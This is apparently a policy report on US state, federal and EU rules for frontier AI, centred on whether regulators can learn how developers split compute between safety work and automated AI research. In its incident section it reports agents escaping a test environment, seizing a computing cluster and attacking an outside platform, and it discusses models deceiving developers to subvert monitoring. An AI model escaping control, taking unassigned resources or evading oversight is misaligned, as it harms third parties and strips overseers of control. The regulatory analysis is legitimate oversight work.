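The duty also covers only frontier models. The developer's smaller distilled model, trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, would be cheaper to run as a research agent. If the developer used that model for most of its automated research, the summaries would omit most of its AI labor.

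### Incident reports and whistleblowers

All frontier developers, including those with little revenue, must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model, which is the closest the report comes to covering AI labor.

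LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the state laws don't specify what investigation should follow an incident or what evidence companies must keep. The incident rules don't require companies to keep logs of what the agents did and on which chips, though these logs would be the best evidence of how much work the agents were doing and for whom.

The state might learn more from employees than from the documents. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to handle the risk of critical safety incidents if they go to the attorney general or a federal authority with reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. IFP notes that this could apply to automated AI research. A safety researcher whose team had lost its chips would still have to connect the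 loss to such a danger or violation, and a change in the company's priorities would probably not be enough. Late amendments to the bill removed its protection for contractors.

### What New York changes in 2027

New York's RAISE Act copies California's framework and transparency report requirements almost word for word, so a company can largely reuse its California documents. The laws differ mainly in who receives the other reports and how quickly. This comparison draws on the text of California's SB 53 and on guides to the New York act by the law firm Davis Polk and by Pozza, Scott and White (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

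| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient of reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Every three months, unless the department agrees to another reasonable schedule |
| Passing summaries to other agencies | Not mentioned | Allowed, at the office's discretion |
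| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Disclosure statement | None | Every two years, and after certain changes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act |
| Maximum penalty for most violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The schedule may matter most for internal use. A company that had told California it would report once a year would still need New York's agreement to do the same there. Without it, the company would have to produce a summary every quarter. New York's summaries are also confidential, but the new office may share them with the state's attorney general and other agencies. The act is no more specific than SB 53 about what the summaries must contain.

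The 72 hours for reporting an incident start when the developer determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. A company with poor monitoring could therefore report an incident long after it happened and still meet the deadline.

The disclosure statement is the only entirely new document. A large frontier developer must file it before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York. According to Pozza and colleagues, it must give the names under which the company does business, the addresses of its head office and its New York offices, and the names of everyone who owns 5% or more of it. A privately held company must also name anyone who owned that much at any time in the past five years. The department may require additional information, but the act itself doesn't require any about chips, compute or research staff.

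New York learns from the statement that a company is working on a frontier model, possibly before the public knows. A developer that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, which is what the made-up developer spends on its 100,000 chips every 18 seconds at $2 per chip-hour.

### Would either law have covered OpenAI's July 2026 incident?

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days, that hundreds of agents coordinated their actions, and that OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

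IFP argued in August 2026 that neither state's law requires disclosures specific to automated AI research, and gave this incident as an example of what companies could leave undisclosed. The text of SB 53 supports the general claim, since none of the required contents mentions automated research. The example is harder to check because an event counts as a critical safety incident if it meets any one of the definition's four parts.

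| What makes an incident reportable | The July incident |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury | No reported death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | A cyberattack without human oversight, but no reported harm near 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no reported death or injury |
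| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Only the rule on deception applies without actual harm, and a regulator could have argued that it covered the July incident. According to IFP, the agents worked together to break out of their test environment and took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters before attacking outsiders. The exception for tests might not have helped OpenAI, because a test of hacking skills isn't necessarily designed to make a model deceive the company running it. And an unsupervised cyberattack is one of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk.

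The weak point is deception, which the law doesn't define. An agent that escapes through a software flaw hasn't necessarily deceived anyone. California's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI ran its tests without proper oversight and ignored or missed signs of trouble for weeks. If so, the agents may not have needed to deceive anyone, and the poor monitoring would have made the incident less likely to be reportable.

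California officials agreed with IFP that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law's wording left some room for the opposite answer, but this is how the state applied it. New York's act was not yet in effect, but its criteria are essentially the same and would probably have led to the same result. OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily.

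Late amendments to SB 53 narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. The whistleblower section has its own definition of a critical safety incident, which is broader in at least one respect. Under that definition, unauthorized access to a model's weights counts if it results in property damage, whereas the reporting rule requires death or injury.

SB 53 also penalizes large developers for breaking their own frameworks and for making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general accuses OpenAI of similar conduct, including failing to follow its internal policies. The caption of the November 2026 complaint cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws but not SB 53. The complaint could still rely on SB 53, because an unfair competition claim can rest on violations of other laws. A breach of OpenAI's framework could be hard to prove,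 because its risk process covers internal models only "in some cases".

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's proposed definition, which covers only conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This would include the attack on Hugging Face but probably not the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster, which involved no third party. However, OpenAI also proposed stronger protection against models that get around internal controls.

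The takeover is the more interesting event for anyone trying to account for AI labor, because the agents had apparently gained control of chips that nobody had assigned to them. A record of how managers had divided the company's compute would have been wrong for as long as the agents controlled those chips. Even if the law had required OpenAI to report the incident, OpenAI would not have had to state how many chips the agents used.

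### Who checks what developers write?

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study published on 10 November with Scott Singer as lead writer, examines how California should implement SB 53. One contributor has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports. The study describes a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management, because they have most of the expertise, and to disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims. The aim is to gather evidence about AI's risks so that lawmakers neither act too early on a guess nor wait too long.

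Much depends on decisions California has yet to make, such as how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident information. Ziosi and the other contributors also say the state still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

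SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. Unlike the Illinois law, it requires no audit. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers submit, but it isn't required to review the internal-use summaries. The main safeguard is the ban on materially false or misleading statements, which has an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company's estimate of its own safety share would often qualify for the exception because the line between safety and capabilities is so uncertain.

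*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticized the law early, arguing that "mere transparency is insufficient". It acknowledged that the law holds developers to their own commitments. That doesn't help with compute, because the published frameworks make no commitments about how much safety will get. The Carnegie study defends SB 53 as a first step that will produce evidence for later policies. This defense is fair for incidents and safeguards but weaker for the division of compute, because companies can comply fully for years without producing any evidence about it.

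California Governor Newsom has signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. On 18 November the state published recommendations that go further, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations call for mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment; wider incident reporting; transparency about automated AI research; and a power to cap how much AI systems work on their own successors.

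A bill followed within weeks. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that it would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving developers can devote to such self-improvement, with the Office of Emergency Services adjusting the limits every quarter. To enforce these limits, the office would need to know how each company divides its compute, which companies don't currently have to report to the office.

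## What did the 2023 US executive order require, and what is left of it?

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training the largest AI models and from anyone with a very large computing cluster. Unlike the laws of the EU, California and New York, which cover models and how companies manage their risks, the order also covered the hardware a company had. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule that would have made the reports routine, and no executive order since has restored mandatory reports on compute.

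### Reports on models and on hardware

Section 4.2 of the order set out the reporting duties (Federal Register, 2023). They rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defense.

The first set of duties applied to companies developing "dual-use foundation models", or showing that they intended to. These are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duties covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Companies had to report on three subjects:

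1. Their current and planned work on training, developing or producing these models, including how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers.
2. Who owned and held the model weights, and how the company protected them.
3. The results of red-team tests, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives.

The red-team results had to include any tests of whether a model could help people get biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. The three subjects companies had to report on did not include the amount of compute they had used. But the duties began before training and did not depend on a release, so they covered models a company kept for its own researchers.

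The second set of duties applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster", whether or not they trained AI models themselves. They had to report that the cluster existed, where it was, and how much computing power it had.

The order also directed the department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could be useful for cyberattacks, and to identify the customer.

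Some of this reporting did happen. On 26 January 2024 the department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. The Defense Production Act keeps their answers confidential.

### A cluster of 100,000 chips

The order's temporary test for a large cluster had three parts. The machines had to be in a single data center, with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), and have a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second. If the made-up developer keeps its 100,000 chips in one place, and each can do about 10^15 operations per second, its capacity is:

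100,000 × 10^15 = 10^20 operations per second

It reaches the threshold exactly. The rule that the department proposed in 2024 would have required more than 10^20, so the developer would not have met it. That rule also raised the required network speed to more than 300 Gbit/s and dropped the single-data-center condition, so two buildings with a fast enough link could count as one cluster.

Whether a developer this close to the threshold exceeds it depends on rounding and on the number format. The H100's more precise speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second puts the developer about 1% below the threshold. If the department used the chip's speed for 8-bit numbers, which is twice as high, the developer would be far above the threshold, and about 50,000 chips would be enough to reach it. The proposed rule specified the maximum speed "for AI training, without sparsity" (sparsity means skipping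 some calculations, which lets chip makers advertise higher speeds), but it did not specify a number format.

The cluster threshold and the model threshold are reasonably consistent, since a cluster that meets the first could train a model that exceeds the second in a month. At full speed, a cluster with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second needs a million seconds, or about 12 days, to do 10^26 operations. At 40% utilization it needs 29 days.

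Reports on hardware would also have given officials a total to compare a model with. At 40% utilization, the developer's cluster can do this much computation in a year:

10^20 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds × 0.40 ≈ 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP

The developer's final training run took 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP. An official who knew both this figure and the cluster's capacity could work out that the run accounted for only about a tenth of what the cluster could do, and would have an obvious reason to ask about the rest. Neither the AI Office nor California gets both figures.

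The comparison would have been rough. A cluster report gives the cluster's capacity, not how much it was used, so the official would have had to assume a utilization rate and assume that the chips were never idle. If a company's chips were spread across several places without fast links between them, it might have had no single cluster above the threshold. If a developer rented its chips, the cloud company would have possessed the cluster, and the order did not explicitly require that company to name the developer.

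### How the 2024 rule would have worked

In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed a permanent reporting system to follow the one-time survey. Its press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), presented the system as a way to assess AI capabilities relevant to defense. The full proposal, in the Federal Register (2024), explains that the military and its suppliers would increasingly rely on frontier AI models, so the government needed to know which companies were building them, how reliable the models were, and how well companies protected them from theft.

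The rule applied to American companies, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. Conducting a training run with more than 10^26 operations triggered it, as did acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a large cluster.

| Step | When | What the company sends |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October | An email identifying the training runs and clusters, including those planned for the next six months |
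| First answers | Within 30 days of getting the bureau's questions | Answers to all of them |
| Corrections | Within 14 days of hearing that something is incomplete | A revised version |
| Clarifications | Within 7 days, unless the bureau grants an extension | Answers to follow-up questions |
| Nothing to report | The next seven quarterly dates | A statement that there is no such activity |

The six-month look-ahead would have given the government early warning. If the made-up developer had planned in March to start its final run on 1 September, the run would have appeared in its 15 April notice, four and a half months before it began. Under the EU's two-week rule, the notice could come much later. If a company decided on a training run at short notice, the run would first appear in a later quarter's email.

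The notice could be brief, because most of the information would come from the companies' answers to the bureau's questions. These answers were confidential under the Defense Production Act, which forbids publishing them unless the president determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defense. The public would therefore have learned nothing directly about any one company.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds in September 2024, and that complying with the rule would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two weeks of one person's time every quarter. The bureau had not yet written the questions, so the estimate may have been low.

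### Could the bureau have asked how a company divided its compute?

The bureau's questions had to address four topics but could go beyond them. Three matched the subjects in the order, and the fourth was "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of the models, or activities and risks that raised national security concerns. A question about how many chip-hours a company gave to safety research would fit the fourth topic fairly well.

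However, the fourth topic had a weak basis in the order. The proposal presents it as a requirement of section 4.2, but that section lists only the first three topics. A company that didn't want to reveal its safety share could have argued that the bureau had added its own category. The bureau could have replied that the Defense Production Act gives the president broad power to demand information, even on topics the order doesn't list.

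The bureau would have had a stronger basis for asking about compute under the first topic, which covered all activities related to training or *developing* these models. Experiments, unreleased models and the work of AI research agents are all part of developing a model, so the bureau could plausibly have asked how much compute each of them used. The question would not have been unusual, since the bureau's surveys of other industries usually ask for comparable information about employment, research and development, and investment.

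The reporting requirement less clearly covered chips that serve customers, because running a finished model isn't obviously part of training or developing one. The bureau could have worked around this by asking for research compute and comparing it with the capacity of the company's clusters. The made-up developer's answers would show that the final run, safety research and other research used 60% of the cluster's chip time, and the bureau could infer that serving customers used most of the remaining 40%.

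The government might not have asked about the division of compute, because the proposal does not mention it. The closest statement in the proposal is that the government needs to know about companies' "cybersecurity resources and practices". Any question also had to relate to national defense. The government might have argued that safety research was relevant because the military can't use unreliable models. But a company could have replied that its safety test results were better evidence of reliability than the number of chips its safety team had.

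The trigger had a gap that matters more now than it did in 2024. The bureau would send its questions after a company gave notice of a large training run or a *new* cluster. On a literal reading, a company that already had its cluster and trained no model above the threshold had nothing to notify. It could run thousands of research agents on those chips, email the bureau each quarter for seven quarters to say it had no relevant activity, and report nothing after that. In practice, most companies with that many agents would also be training large models, so the bureau could still have questioned them.

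### The objections

Several business groups objected to the frequency of the reports. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) argued that nothing justified quarterly reporting and asked for annual reports. SIIA (2024), which represents software companies, raised concerns about the quarterly requirement. Annual reports would have been less work, but if they still looked only six months ahead, they would have given no advance notice for half of each year. A company could have planned, started and finished a three-month training run between two reports.

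CCIA (2024), another technology industry group, wanted companies to be able to confirm that a previously reported model or cluster was still in operation without describing it again. The proposed rule already allowed a simple notification when nothing had changed. CCIA's complaint that the definition of a "training run" was unclear was stronger. The order counted all the operations used to train a *model*, while the proposed rule counted those in a *training run*, defined as any process by which a model learns from data. If a company trained a model with 0.8 × 10^26 operations and later added 0.3 × 10^26 of reinforcement learning, the model would exceed the order's threshold. Under the proposed rule, the company could argue that these were two runs and that neither was large enough to report. CCIA asked for a list of activities that companies would not have to report.

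The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a free-market advocacy group, asked the bureau to withdraw the rule. It argued that the rule abused a Korean War-era law, would burden developers, and would threaten their proprietary information. The confidentiality provisions partly address the last concern, since they barred officials from publishing what companies sent. A leak or hack was still possible, and the bureau itself called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. Omaar (2024) wrote in the Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* that the rule could put open-source AI at a disadvantage, and asked the bureau to adjust the reporting requirements for such models.

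Groups worried about AI risk supported the rule or wanted a stronger one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2024) supported reporting on both models and clusters because the government might need the information to prevent or halt dangerous development. The Future of Life Institute's submission, *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for* (Chaudhry 2024), recommended broader quarterly reports on red-teaming and safety practices, a confidential channel for workers at AI companies, and a registry of chips. A registry would have helped the bureau check the cluster reports, which otherwise depended on companies to disclose their clusters.

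### Revocation

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Three days later he signed a new AI order, which Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* reproduces.

The Commerce Department had not finalized its rule by then, so the quarterly reports never began. It is unclear whether the department ever formally withdrew the proposal, but this makes little practical difference because a proposed rule is not binding and the order it was meant to carry out is no longer in force. The Defense Production Act did not depend on the order, so a later administration could try to use it again.

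The order's most durable part has been its threshold of 10^26 operations, which the three state laws use. None of them adopted the order's cluster threshold or its requirement to report on hardware.

### Voluntary reviews since June 2026

The federal government has since returned to examining frontier models, but developers take part voluntarily. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, asks developers to let officials examine new models for 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Officials decide which models to cover through classified tests of their hacking abilities, instead of by compute, as section 4.2 of the 2023 order did. The Congressional Research Service describes a shift from AI safety, such as whether a model's values match people's, to security against cyberattacks.

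It adds that participating companies might face more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-team results. Officials could also ask about compute, but the order gives them no power to require an answer.

Outsiders could not check what the government was asking for. Nolan reported in August that the administration was not publishing the framework for these reviews, which followed a White House meeting with the leading AI companies (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). In a letter dated 9 September, advocacy groups asked the president to release the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The 2024 rule would also have kept companies' answers secret, but anyone could read the rule itself and object to it.

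### The "super intelligence" order and the accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order on "super intelligence" and, separately, an accord with six AI companies. The order replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal communications, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the new term keeps the existing legal definition of AI for now. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. The order instructs federal agencies. It does not deal with monitoring superhuman AI or call on developers to report their compute or automated research.

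Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon, which have signed the EU's code, did not sign the accord. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that "super intelligence" in the accord means AI, so its commitments aren't limited to future systems.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

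| Layer | Who does it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company's own staff | Monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking |
| 2 | An internal team | Check that these controls work and that the company fixes problems |
| 3 | An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the other three and make sure the company fixes problems |

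None of the layers requires a report on compute or on automated AI research. The reports the accord does require go to a committee of the company's own board, not to the government or the public. An outside auditor might well notice that the monitoring team had too few chips to do its job, and tell the board. But the auditor would have no particular reason to examine long-term safety research, which isn't a control on any current model.

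The accord covers automated research only where it overlaps with these controls. The first layer is supposed to prevent failures such as an internal research agent breaking into another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July. A company whose agent did this would not have to disclose how many agents it was running or what they were working on.

The accord also has no enforcement mechanism. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Trump called it "morally binding" and continues to oppose federal legislation, though bills on frontier AI are before Congress. The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and they could use those meetings to agree on a common way to measure how they divide their compute, but the accord doesn't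 require them to.

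## Could regulators demand allocation data with the powers they already have?

Several regulators could probably get some data on how a developer allocates its compute today, but none has a clear right to all of it. The European Commission can demand information it needs to check compliance with the AI Act. Two American powers, the Defense Production Act's surveys and the Federal Trade Commission's special reports, can cover more of a company's business. New York will be able to add reporting duties by regulation from January 2027. These powers differ in who can use them, what has to happen first, how much of the company a request can cover, and whether the answers become public.

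### Requests for information in the EU

The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, may ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model for the documentation the EU AI Act requires it to keep. The Commission may also ask for "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, according to its *Article 91* page. It doesn't have to suspect a breach, but its request must state the legal basis and purpose, the information it wants, the deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending a request.

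A request can also begin with the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. If the panel gives good reasons, the European Commission may ask a company for information that is necessary and proportionate for the panel's work. The panel's members are well placed to propose a question about compute, because the Commission lists compute measurement among their fields of expertise and the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October 2026.

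*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that, under the Commission's guidelines, companies that haven't signed the Code of Practice can expect more requests for information and should provide more detail. Meta is the most prominent company that hasn't signed.

### What the AI Office has asked so far

The AI Office sent its first letters three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. Each had the heading "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler.

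Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers keep people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of released models. It sent these questions to only some of the leading developers because it was already talking closely with others. It separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

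OpenAI and Anthropic later received requests about their agents' attacks on outside organizations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient. In November the Commission asked for more. According to Uuk's summary, the questions covered the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

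*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December 2026 or January 2027. Officially, the Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

None of the reported questions is about how a company divides its compute. The question about changed safety practices comes closest. A company could answer it by saying it had doubled the number of chips it uses to monitor its agents, but it could also just describe a new approval procedure.

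### Is the safety share "necessary"?

The Commission has a similar power in competition law, which also limits it to "necessary" information. The EU's courts have generally accepted a request if the Commission could reasonably expect the answer to help it decide whether a company broke the rules. They have been stricter about how clearly the Commission must explain why it is asking. In the 2016 *HeidelbergCement* case, the Court of Justice annulled a long questionnaire to a cement company because the Commission had explained its suspicions too vaguely. If the courts treat Article 91 the same way, the Commission would need to link a compute question to a specific duty.

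Article 55 is the obvious power to use. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate those risks, including risks from developing the models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* mentions loss of human control over AI among the dangers these duties address. Signatories of the code have also promised to give their risk managers appropriate resources, including compute. The code isn't binding in itself, but a company that uses it to show compliance with Article 55 has little basis for objecting when officials check whether it kept that promise.

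Officials can't check that if the company says only that its resources are appropriate. They need an amount and something to compare it with. Using 500 chips to monitor a developer's research agents may be plenty if the agents run on 2,000 chips and far too little if they run on 40,000. On this argument, the Commission needs to know how much compute goes to the activities that create the risk and how much goes to controlling it. A safety share compares the two. Article 91 also concerns the *provider's* compliance, so its wording doesn't limit questions to the properties of one model.

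A company's lawyers would first point out that the duties in Article 55 apply to particular models. A company-wide percentage also covers chips that serve customers with older models, experiments on models that may never reach the market, and alignment research on models that don't exist yet. Much of this work may fall under the Act's exemption for research. Constantin reports that lawyers have already argued that the exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's authority, even though testing involves a specific model.

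The lawyers could add that the Act sets no minimum share of compute for safety, so the Commission couldn't tell from a company's share whether it had complied. The Commission could learn more about the danger a model poses by testing it or asking about a particular safeguard, and either would expose fewer business secrets.

These objections are convincing against a demand for a single company-wide percentage, but much weaker against a narrower request. The Commission could name a model and ask how many chip-hours the company used last quarter to evaluate it, how many it used to monitor internal agents running on it, and how many those agents used. Each figure would relate to that model and to the duty to mitigate its risks.

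In the earlier example, the made-up developer ran coding agents on 10,000 chips and monitored them with 500. The narrower request would reveal both numbers, so an official could see that there was one monitoring chip for every 20 agent chips. The Commission would also learn something about AI labor, which the documentation form doesn't cover. Like California's summaries, though, the answer would leave out the developer's other 3,500 safety chips and the research chips that weren't running agents.

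The possible proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could change what such requests can cover. Stanciuc writes that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. If the EU's courts agreed, the Commission could more easily justify questions about research compute. If they ruled that the research exemption covers the incidents, even the narrower request would be hard to justify, except for agents that the company also uses outside research.

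### Evaluations of a model

Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can also evaluate a model itself if a company's answers under Article 91 were insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. An alert from the scientific panel can prompt an evaluation.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to demand access to the source code, the model's weights, and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and to demand every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company turn off logging of what the evaluators do.

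Large clusters run scheduling software, which assigns each job to a group of chips and usually records who submitted it. An evaluator given an engineer's access to this infrastructure might be able to see those records, which would be better evidence of how a company uses its chips than a summary written for regulators. However, the access has to be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. Officials testing whether a model can escape its environment could justify looking at the jobs that involve that model, but would struggle to justify looking at the rest.

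Before demanding access, the AI Office may hold a dialogue with the company about its internal testing, safeguards, and "other internal procedures and measures" against systemic risk. The AI Office could easily ask about the safety team's compute budget then, though the article doesn't oblige the company to take part.

### Measures, commitments and fines

Article 93 lets the Commission act on what it finds by telling a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk, or by restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. In September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman raised the possibility of recalls, but only in "extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Spending little on safety research would probably not qualify on its own.

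Commitments are a more promising use of the article. If a company offers during a dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this with competition cases, where companies often change their behavior in return for an end to an investigation. OpenAI or Anthropic could offer to keep the compute used for monitoring above a certain fraction of the compute used by agents, and to send the AI Office the figures every month. The Commission would then receive data that it might never have obtained by demanding it. But the company would have to make the offer, and it would probably do so only if it feared a worse outcome.

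The implementing regulation already covers cases where companies share information in real time or nearly so, and lets the Commission decide the method and how long the sharing lasts. A weekly count of chip-hours would be technically simpler. But the provision only governs how information is shared, and doesn't give the Commission a right to information it couldn't otherwise get.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the made-up developer, with revenue of about $700 million, 3% is $21 million. *Article 101* applies the same maximum to companies that ignore requests for information or supply misleading answers, although Christoph gives a maximum of 1% for ignoring requests. According to Euractiv, a company that ignores a first request gets a second one before it risks a fine.

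The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Each investigative step, including a new request for information, restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court. A company that exaggerated its safety compute in 2026 could therefore still be fined in the 2030s. It could appeal to the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes.

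### Who in the EU would see the answer?

The public probably would not see allocation data that the Commission obtained. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission may not disclose business secrets or other confidential information, which would normally include a breakdown of a company's compute. But the implementing regulation lets the Commission decide that the information isn't secret, or that there is an overriding interest in disclosing it. The company then has a week to object, after which the Commission may still set a date for publication. Since Anthropic has voluntarily published its safety share for one week of July 2026, a competitor would have some difficulty arguing that such a percentage must always stay secret.

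A competitor's lawyers might see more than the public. Suppose the Commission used Anthropic's figures as a benchmark in a case against OpenAI. OpenAI's outside lawyers and technical experts could read the full documents under strict terms, but they could not show them to OpenAI's staff. If one of them took a job at OpenAI or a rival within three years of the investigation, they would have to tell the Commission.

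Even within the AI Office, few people would have time to study the figures. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most powerful models as small, and cites a recommendation that the AI Office have at least 160 staff working on general-purpose models by 2030.

### The attorneys general of California and New York

State attorneys general can already demand records when they investigate a suspected violation. California's Government Code lets the attorney general issue subpoenas and written questions. New York's Executive Law lets its attorney general do the same when investigating repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business. In both states, a company can ask a court to block a demand that is not reasonably connected to the investigation.

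Most allocation data would be hard to connect to a violation. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require developers to devote any particular amount of compute to safety, so an attorney general can't investigate a company just for using too little. The connection is easier to show if a developer publishes the share of its compute that goes to safety, because its records of chip use would be the best evidence of whether that figure was misleading. But this also gives developers a reason not to publish the figure.

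California's attorney general could also seek allocation data through the lawsuit against OpenAI over the July 2026 attack, because each side in a civil case can demand relevant documents and answers from the other. The state alleges that OpenAI ran its tests without proper oversight, so the number of people and chips assigned to watching the agents is plainly relevant. OpenAI's total research compute is less relevant, although the state could argue that it needs the total for comparison. Judges often keep commercial information confidential before trial, but some of it could become public at trial. The answers would describe the months around the incident, and the state would have no right to an update after the case ended.

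California's Office of Emergency Services has less authority. It receives incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks, but SB 53 gives it no general power to demand other information or add items to the reports. Its staff could ask a company how much compute supports the safeguards described in a summary, but the company could decline to answer.

### New York's power to write new rules

Unlike California's office, New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services can add reporting requirements. Pozza and colleagues report that it may issue regulations with "additional reporting or publication requirements to facilitate safety and transparency". One example in the RAISE Act is information after a critical safety incident. From January 2027, the office could propose requiring large frontier developers to report every three months how much compute they use for each purpose,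 alongside the summaries of internal-use risks they already have to send.

The office could not demand allocation data immediately because, as Davis Polk notes, it must first publish a proposed rule and take comments. Companies and researchers could then debate the definition of safety work before anyone had to apply it. The office charges large frontier developers for its running costs, so it has a way to fund the specialists who would review the data.

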